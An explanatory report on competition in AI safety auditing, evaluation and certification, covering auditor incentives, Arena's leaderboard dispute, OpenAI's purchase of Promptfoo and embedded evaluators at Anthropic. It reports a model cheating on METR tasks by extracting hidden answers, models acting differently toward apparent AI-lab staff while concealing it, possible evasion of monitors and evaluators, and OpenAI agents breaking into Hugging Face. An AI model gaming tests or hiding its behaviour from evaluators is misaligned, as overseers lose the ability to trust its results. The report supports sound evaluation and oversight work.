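# Competition and Market Structure in AI Safety Auditing, Evaluation and Certification

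## What AI assurance is and how its market works

AI assurance is work that gives people grounds to believe a claim about an AI system or the company that built it. The claim might be that a chatbot will refuse to help make a biological weapon, or that a hiring tool treats men and women alike. The term came to AI from accountancy, cyber security and quality management, according to a UK government notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the official listing of public contracts.

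AI companies also check their own products, but outsiders have reason to discount their favourable results, and many organisations that use AI lack the staff to check it themselves. A market for outside checks has therefore developed. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* counts both independent researchers and fee-charging firms as providers, and describes efforts so far as "fragmented and incomplete". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) reached a similar conclusion.

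### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

Testing means running a system and recording what it does. The tester often uses an evaluation suite, which is a fixed set of tests with a scoring method. Anyone who has the suite can run it on a model. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

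An audit compares a company's claims or practices with stated criteria. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the company. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the company's methods and evidence. METR also saw unredacted material, so it could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Several of them work for METR or other evaluators, so they stand to benefit from more auditing.

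Certification produces a formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. BSI, the British standards company, certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to run its AI work. The certificate confirms that a company has such a system but does not establish that its model is safe.

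Accreditation is official confirmation that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. In the UK, it comes from UKAS, the national accreditation service. BSI (2025) announced that in November 2025 it became the first certifier UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. In August 2026, PECB (2026), a company that certifies professionals, reported the first UKAS accreditation for certifying people who audit AI management systems.

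### Who buys it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, buy tests and reviews of those models, mostly by choice. Developer payments and philanthropy together fund most of the organisations that assess the models.

Companies that deploy AI are a different kind of customer. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as key sectors for specialised assurance firms. Most buyers DSIT studied wanted protection from reputational damage. Some also considered the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring algorithms when deciding what to buy.

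Governments buy assurance for the AI systems they use themselves. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports that British police outsourced independent testing of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Interviewees gave three reasons for outsourcing: a shortage of skills, a shortage of money and a wish for independent results. The intelligence agencies, which adopted AI early and had the staff, still do most of their assurance in-house.

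Insurers need assurance because they must price a risk with little loss history. Some have excluded AI-related harm from their policies altogether. Audits could supply the missing data. Brundage and colleagues list insurers among those who might one day pay for audits, though this remains a proposal for frontier models.

### Why it is hard to buy well

The reader of an audit report learns very little about how well the auditor worked. A careful auditor who found no fault and a careless one who barely looked can issue the same clean report, and readers can tell the two apart only if a failure comes to light later. *Audit the Auditors* (2026), a theoretical model of oversight in company auditing, starts from this difficulty. In the model, an auditor who makes more effort is less likely to give a clean opinion on misstated accounts, but without effective oversight the auditor has little incentive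 to make that effort.

Readers of AI assessments are in an even worse position. Developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. The documents that developers publish with a new model often omit the methods of outside tests, and sometimes the tester's name. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and they have no agreed threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability.

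Buyers in the wider market also have little help in telling good work from bad. DSIT found no system in the UK for checking that assurance tools do what their sellers promise. It cited a World Privacy Forum review in which more than 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics. That figure includes tools that only mention such a metric, so it overstates the share that would mislead a user.

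Frontier Economics, the consultancy behind the UK market estimates, lists four barriers to growth in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, including information asymmetry and positive externalities. A good audit protects people who pay nothing for it, so the company that pays will tend to buy less auditing than the public would want.

Under an *issuer-pays* arrangement, the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. The term comes from finance, where a company that issues bonds pays to have them rated. The customer in such a market wants a favourable result, but other people rely on that result.

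A flat fee, paid regardless of the findings, removes only the crudest part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect future work, or future access to models, to depend on favorable results. An evaluator cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. Consulting creates another conflict, because a firm that helped design a client's controls is badly placed to find fault with them. The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026) from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, separates consulting from auditing but notes that many vendors work across several categories.

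The issuer-pays arrangement still has practical advantages. The developer has the money and the model, and an auditor can do little without its cooperation. Brundage and colleagues want research into alternatives but don't recommend any, because there is little evidence on how they perform.

*Assessor shopping* means approaching several assessors and using only the one that gives a favourable result. It can work even if every assessor is honest. Suppose that each assessor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, and that assessors' errors are independent. If a company can consult up to five assessors and stop at the first pass, its chance of getting a wrong pass rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The public sees one clean report whether the company consulted one assessor or several. Confidential contracts make the practice hard to detect, which is why Brundage and colleagues want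 standard terms of engagement and disclosure of financial ties.

### What pushes the market towards few firms or many

Auditor shopping also complicates the usual case for competition. Brundage and colleagues favour a large and varied pool of auditors because it encourages better methods and avoids dependence on one firm's judgment. But when the assessed party chooses its auditor, each new entrant also gives it another chance to find a lenient one.

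The standard measure of how far a few firms dominate is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with 25% of the market each give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and ten firms with 10% each give 10 × 10² = 1,000. A monopoly gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a count of firms alone can understate concentration. If one of four firms has 70% of the market and the others have 10% each, the index is 5,200, more than double the figure for four equal firms.

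Several forces push the assurance market towards a high HHI. Reputation is probably the strongest, because readers who cannot judge the work rely on the provider's name. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups looked for familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. Professional buyers also favour suppliers they know. An interviewee told Karner and colleagues that British police cannot describe sensitive work to the whole market, so they tend to return to the same handful of vetted companies. The police worry about becoming locked in to assurance suppliers as well as AI suppliers.

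Fixed costs also favor auditors with many clients, which can spread the expense. An auditor of frontier models needs secure facilities, computing power and hard-to-find staff before it serves its first client. Official recognition takes time and money too. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites the Common Criteria, an older scheme for security products, in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the price.

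However, recognition can also let more firms into the market. UKAS had seven certifiers in its first group for ISO/IEC 42001, and twelve more had applied. With equal market shares, seven firms would give an HHI of about 1,430 and nineteen about 530. It is unclear how the firms will actually divide the business, and BSI had a head start.

Other parts of the market remain fragmented because the work requires specialist skills. Among evaluators of frontier models, Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI systems and SecureBio in biological risk, and neither could easily do the other's job. The whole field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that it probably has a few hundred full-time staff in specialised non-profits and government institutes, including roughly 15 to 20 at Apollo.

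Local rules also divide the market. A certifier may need separate recognition in each country. By March 2026, BSI held accreditations from British, Dutch and American bodies for the same standard, according to BSI (2026). Entering the cheaper end of the market costs little. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, by the UK regulators' forum DRCF, describes large providers as more likely to offer full technical audits with tailored advice. Smaller ones tend to sell lighter governance reviews, which need neither secure facilities nor access to the model.

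### How large the UK market is

Frontier Economics, commissioned by DSIT, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA). GVA is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they use to produce it, so it is smaller than their sales. A Contracts Finder notice lists a £159,725 contract with Frontier Economics for an AI assurance study from November 2023 to March 2024, so the figures probably describe the market at about that time.

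Of the 524 firms, only 84 are specialised assurance companies, and they account for £0.36 billion of the GVA. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance among other things, and 33 are adopters of AI that do the work in-house. Their products include consulting, training and help with procedures as well as technical tests, and cover bias, privacy and legal compliance as much as safety. The count excludes non-profits and universities, although non-profits do much of the private safety testing of frontier models. The £1.01 billion figure therefore does not measure what the UK spends on independent safety checks.

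The number of firms depends on how an assurance firm is defined. DSIT's 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 firms and also refers to 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without reconciling the two.

The projections for 2035 need similar care:

| Published | GVA in 2035 | Condition | Implied growth a year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | £6.53 billion | Growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many market barriers remain | about 18% |
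| September 2025 | £18.8 billion | The UK addresses barriers to widespread AI adoption | about 30% |

The minister's foreword to the 2024 report ties the lower figure to government action. The report's main text and Frontier Economics both describe it as a continuation of past growth, which is the better reading. DSIT gives a condition for the higher figure but no method. The higher figure would exceed the GVA of the entire UK AI sector in 2024, which the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put at £11.8 billion. This is possible, since the sector's GVA had doubled in a year, but the projection depends largely on how much AI the country will use. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, repeats the higher figure in *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, with the looser condition that "the right conditions are created".

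### Three questions for any assurance market

Neither projection helps predict whether the checks will be honest or who will sell them. Asking the same three questions about every product, whether a credit rating or an audit of a hiring algorithm, is more useful for that.

The party that pays the assessor may not be the one that chooses it. A regulator can pick the auditor and require the company to pay, so the company cannot shop around for an auditor and no public money is needed.

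AI assurance can be point-in-time or continuous. A point-in-time assessment describes a system on one date and is repeated only if someone orders it again. Continuous assurance is an ongoing service that repeats the testing or monitoring on a schedule or after each change. Most outside assessments of frontier models are still point-in-time, although Brundage and colleagues warn that developers update their systems so often that a sound conclusion can mislead within days or weeks. They propose yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, new reviews after events such as a release, and automated monitoring of a model's behaviour. Some evaluators go further and take up lasting positions inside AI companies. Repeating the assessment keeps the evidence current, but it also gives the assessor a steady income from one client, which it will not want to lose.

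How many assessment firms survive and how unequal they are determines whether a company that dislikes one assessor's findings can find another, and whether the company's customers have an alternative when a dominant assessor gets something wrong.

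## Published test suites and continuously run evaluation services

A company that wants evidence about a model can download a published evaluation suite and run it for little more than the cost of computing time. It can also pay a service that tests models continuously. Such services have grown despite the availability of free suites. Arena, which ranks AI models by public vote, launched its first paid product in September 2025 and reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

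### Who makes the suites

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AILuminate, which scores chatbots on their answers to hazardous requests. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a program for writing and running tests. Anthropic has released Petri, which uses AI agents to probe another model for harmful or deceptive behaviour. Inspect and Petri are tools rather than test suites, because the user decides what to test. A consortium, a government and a developer fund this work, so anyone can use the public material free.

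Other suites measure ability rather than safety. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Terminal-Bench consists of coding tasks for agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. A widely used suite is good publicity for a company that sells human-labelled training data. Surge, one such company, built GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents.

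Some vendors give away one product and sell another. Promptfoo, for example, has a free tool for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and a paid security platform for large companies. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026 and says that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026).

### What the services sell

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. A user types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the user votes for the better response before seeing the models' names. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties, and a model that leads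 by 10 points should win about 51%.

Arena's public rankings are free, but developers and other companies pay for detailed analysis of how their models did with its users. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that the price depends on the number of battles, votes and prompts a customer uses. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has acknowledged that this income does not recur the way subscription income does. Investors nevertheless valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

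Arena has little direct competition. Yupp, another crowdsourced ranking start-up, closed in March 2026 despite having raised $33 million, and The Next Web concluded that Arena had no direct competitor left. Sacra, however, describes a smaller rival, Design Arena, which has about ten employees and also sells private evaluations to frontier developers. The largest service still has an advantage. According to its *FAQ*, Arena offers users early access to unreleased models, which attracts them, and developers supply those models because the users are there. More votes then make the scores more precise.

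Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release. It charges its readers for subscriptions, which cost small organisations $417 a month per seat. Larger customers negotiate a price that can include advice and custom tests. The company does not allow providers to pay for results, changes in method or a listing. A service funded by its readers has less reason to please developers than one that depends on their testing budgets. But the ban does not explicitly cover subscriptions or custom work, which a ranked company might also want to buy.

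A third kind of service supplies human attackers. One example is Gray Swan Arena, a public platform run by the red-teaming company Gray Swan and unrelated to the leaderboard. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan co-founder Andy Zou (2025) reported that participants had made every agent on the platform break its rules, with about one violation for every 25 chats. He argued that static suites give a false sense of security because their attacks are fixed in advance, while real attackers adapt. Zou has a product to sell, but his argument holds for any security test that an attacker can read beforehand.

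### Why a suite's result goes stale

A published score most commonly goes out of date because the developer changes the model. Even small changes can affect the score. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two versions of the same model, Aya-Vision-32B, to Arena. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, so part of the gap may be chance. A score can also be for the wrong version from the start. In April 2025, Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick ranked high on Arena. Arena later said that the entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), and added the version that Meta had released.

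Once a test suite is public, its questions and answers may also end up in the text that developers collect to train their next model, which can then score well from memory. Outsiders can seldom prove this because they cannot see the training data. Singh and colleagues measured a milder form of the problem, in which models train on data similar to the test questions but not on the questions themselves. They trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions resembling those that Arena's users ask. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks.

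A suite also loses its value when models score near the maximum. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.68%. A gap of 0.2 points is almost no evidence of which model is better at mathematics. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its main index for the same reason.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In the closest recent measurement, from August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning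 that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. The finding concerns users' identity rather than tests, but a model might also learn to identify evaluators.

### How long a result stays current

A simple calculation shows how much the testing interval matters when models keep changing. It is an illustration, and the rate of change in it is an assumption. Suppose that material changes to a system arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per month. The probability that no change has occurred t months after a test is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval T between tests gives the share of time for which the latest result still describes the current system:

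share current = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With one material change every two months on average, λ is 0.5.

| Tests | Interval T (months) | λT | Share of time current | Months current per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 12 | 6 | 17% | 2.0 |
| Quarterly | 3 | 1.5 | 52% | 6.2 |
| Monthly | 1 | 0.5 | 79% | 9.4 |
| Weekly | 0.23 | 0.115 | 94% | 11.3 |

The first few extra tests add the most. Moving from annual to quarterly testing takes three more tests a year, each adding about 12 percentage points. Moving from quarterly to monthly takes eight more, each adding about 3 points, and moving from monthly to weekly takes 40 more, each adding less than half a point. A buyer with a limited budget therefore gets much of the benefit from quarterly tests. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, also uses quarterly retesting.

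Model changes are not entirely random, because developers know when they are about to release a new version. Testing at each release would therefore keep results more current than running the same number of tests on fixed dates. The formula also treats every material change as making the old result useless, although a change to a model's coding skills may barely affect its answers about biology. But it leaves out leaks and saturation, which can spoil a suite even when the model has not changed, and running a leaked test more often does not make its results less misleading.

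### What a service can add

Repetition alone is not worth much money, since any competent engineer can schedule a free suite to run every night. Services need to offer something else, most obviously secret test items. Artificial Analysis has a private test of office work, AA-Briefcase, and worked with the software company Zapier on another test with hidden items. According to a post preserved by The Code/X Archive, evaluations with private tasks or answers already made up 40% of the company's index by weight before it added the Zapier test in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis says it adds such tests to prevent gaming.

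Outsiders cannot check whether hidden test questions are fair or even correct. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) addresses this problem and counts as private any evaluator that hides some or all of its process, which covers Arena as well as companies that write their own tests. Readers have to trust that the evaluator's questions are sound and that it has not shown them to a customer.

Evaluation services can also test a model before its release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the codename "summit". A developer could also run a free test suite on an unreleased model, but could not easily find thousands of strangers to try the model. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies can examine how staff make decisions as well as how models respond.

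Human judgement is harder to turn into a product. A red-teamer can follow up on a strange response, which a fixed test suite can't do. Monitoring real use also has limits. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting the audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. This is a reasonable objection, because few people ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. A service that only monitors ordinary users could miss that danger completely, whereas a suite can test for it repeatedly.

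The most valuable thing an assessor could sell is a signed conclusion that the assessor is accountable for if it proves wrong. A leaderboard position is not such a conclusion. Arena sells analysis, and Artificial Analysis sells data and advice, so their customers still have to decide for themselves whether a system is safe enough to use.

Arena is moving towards safety. With its October 2026 funding round, it released a ranking of how well models are aligned, meaning how closely they behave as people intend. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes three behaviours that the ranking covers: taking actions the user did not request, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version. In its announcement, Arena called for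 a neutral third party to check for such behaviour and presented itself as beginning to fill that role, though its customers include the kind of developers it would be judging.

### What a suite does better

A published suite is cheap, and anyone can repeat the test. If a developer reports a surprising score, a rival or a student can check it by running the same questions. People also find errors in the questions this way. Users of a published suite don't depend on one vendor staying in business, whereas Yupp's users had to find an alternative in March 2026.

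A suite that stays the same also allows comparison over time. Services find this difficult to offer because they keep improving their tests and replacing stale ones. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 of its index with new grading models, which slightly raised scores. Version 4.2 followed in September with different tests, then 4.3, and by the start of November the company had moved to version 5.0. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of AI models, now records the 4.3.2 and 5.0 scores separately. The changes were sensible, but a buyer who wants to know whether a model has improved since the summer cannot simply subtract its earlier index score from its current one.

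Services have not displaced suites, partly because each benefits from the other. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench and GDP.pdf, which other organisations wrote, alongside its own private tests. The suites' makers reach a wide audience without having to test every new model themselves, and the service gets tests that outsiders can inspect, which makes its private results more credible. If a model does well on the public tests but badly on the private ones, the gap is evidence that the public tests have leaked.

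A sensible buyer could do much the same by running an open suite after every update, which costs little, and paying outsiders to devise new attacks a few times a year. The suite would catch sudden declines in the behaviour it tests, while the outsiders would look for failures that nobody had thought to include in it.

### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

Secret items and fresh votes protect a ranking from memorised answers, but a developer can still distort it by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues studied this practice on Arena using records of about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose own models appear in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to users less often than its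 competitors' models.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard. The paper found none from academic labs. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

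The statistical problem is easy to state. Each measured score is partly luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. If a developer tests N versions and keeps the highest measured score, the expected result is higher than for a single entry:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Here β̂ₖ is the measured strength of version k. The inequality holds even if all the versions are equally good, as long as their scores vary.

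The dispute is mainly about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report two different results from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was chosen arbitrarily. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

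The two estimates imply different amounts of variation in scores between versions. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 will be 2.25 above it. The simulation's gain of 50 points from 20 versions therefore implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while Arena's 11 points from 50 versions implies about 5. Arena's figure appears to cover only chance variation in the votes, whereas the simulation also allows some versions to be stronger than others. New votes will remove the effect of chance but not real differences in strength. Arena thinks those differences should remain, because in its view a good benchmark helps developers find their best model.

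Singh and colleagues also tried the practice on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a smaller model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped. It is right that the gap doesn't show a difference between the copies, because with margins of about 21 points each, chance alone would produce a gap of 17 or more roughly a quarter of the time. But a developer that could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places without improving its model.

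Another part of the argument was mostly about what counts as an open model. Singh and colleagues complained that developers of closed models received most of the data from users' votes and prompts, which they could use for training. OpenAI received about 20% of it and Google about 19%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of activity, not 8.8%. But Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public but whose training data or code may not be. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure. The large closed developers have an advantage under either definition.

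Arena also denied having a secret policy. It said it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had room for. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. This fairly answers the charge of formal favouritism, but equal permission still helps companies most when they can afford to build dozens of versions.

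Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of abandoned versions, and to limit private testing to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends. But once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test.

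Arena has improved its rules in other ways. It now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a launch-day score for a model tested early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena also keeps a public list of models retired from its battles, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing, when the official list had only 47. These changes address luck in the voting and cases like Llama 4 Maverick. Developers can still make private attempts, which resembles assessor shopping, except that the developer brings many models to one assessor rather than one model to many assessors.

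### Who buys the testers

A testing firm can also lose its independence by being bought by a company whose products it tests. The clearest example is Promptfoo, whose purchase OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026, subject to the usual closing conditions. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier valuation of $119 million, after investors put in $22 million.

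OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's automated attacks and reporting into Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run AI agents. This will probably make many agents safer, because customers who would never have hired a tester will get tests by default. But the seller of the agent will also supply the evidence that it is secure, so a customer, insurer or regulator who wants an independent view will have to get it from someone else. Compliance software raises a related problem when one vendor both prepares a company for a security report and arranges the audit.

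The purchase is part of a wider pattern. SecurityWeek recorded 13 cyber security deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024, though they made up only 3% of the 426 deals it tracked in 2025. The count is rough because it does not separate firms that test AI from those that use AI to sell other kinds of security. The increase shows growing interest from buyers, but the count does not measure how much testing capacity has moved inside larger companies.

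OpenAI has promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source tool. If it stopped, users could still run the published code, an advantage over closed services. But the tool will stay useful only if someone adds new attacks as models change, and the people who know the code best would be working for one of the companies whose models it tests. Users of Anthropic's or Google's models may reasonably wonder how much effort OpenAI will put into supporting those models, or into publishing attacks that work on its own models.

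No developer has acquired Arena or Artificial Analysis, but separate ownership is only one part of independence. Arena depends on developers for money and access to unreleased models. Artificial Analysis relies more on its readers, so it is freer to publish a bad score, but it has much less access to unreleased systems. Firms that look separate can also share an investor. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has invested in both Arena and Promptfoo. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute cannot be acquired, and Inspect does not depend on customers. These bodies do need continued public funding, and they need the developer's permission to test unreleased models.

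## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, outside evaluators usually saw a frontier model only shortly before its release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and can see much more than the finished model. The two companies grant very different amounts of access, and both keep some control over what the evaluators publish.

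### From short tests to lasting access

In an early example of pre-release testing, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development, and of its safeguards. The two government institutes have since become the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

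By June 2026 this kind of testing had run into problems. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR trusted neither number, but judged, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of others.

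METR also saw a problem that better tasks would not fix. OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving in fairly obvious ways, and this reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But if a later model appears to misbehave less, it may only have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator needs to examine the company's internal systems to tell whether the model's behaviour has actually improved.

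Apollo Research made a related argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm while its developer is using it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Apollo pointed to the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argued that testing the final version could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier. The argument is sound, though Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

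METR had already begun to examine companies' internal systems more closely, though only for limited periods. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

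Both companies made public promises in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack emerged. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too.

### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the terms. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

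Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the removed information.

Anthropic compared the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR has a desk inside the company and daily contact with it. But METR lacks a regulator's legal powers and sees only what Anthropic has agreed to show it.

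METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of such access. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

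For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its latest round of assessments to August through October, so the work may have begun under older terms. The redactions matter more than usual because much of the hidden evidence, METR acknowledged, had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't check whether METR chose the right one.

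Much less is public about the terms for SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk. Developers already used its virology test, which Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists among the three most common public benchmarks in their own biological risk evaluations. Anthropic is also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### The Accenture deal

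Anthropic's other evaluator, Accenture, is also one of its largest customers. On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over the next five years in building capacity for such work.

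That averages $200 million a year from each company. The figure is expected spending rather than a fee, and it covers building capacity in the field, so the price of evaluating Claude can't be inferred from it. It is still very large for this market. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about a fourteenth of what each company expects to spend in total.

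Accenture's business with Anthropic creates a conflict of interest. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the consultancy's staff on Claude. TechInformed reported that the group includes engineers who build Claude into clients' systems. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were also to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, other parts of Accenture would have to explain it to clients who had bought Claude on their advice. Company auditors who also sell consulting face a similar problem.

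Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's evaluation fees, whereas a small specialist might depend on them. It also knows how businesses use Claude and has good reason to want faults found before its clients run into them, but it has much less incentive to publish those faults.

Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a dedicated Claude practice, so it fits this test poorly. Anthropic has said that it will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It has also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

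METR says it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. It relies on donations, though developers have given it model access and tokens (credit for running their models). It therefore has no reason to fear losing a developer's fee, but it could still worry about losing access.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

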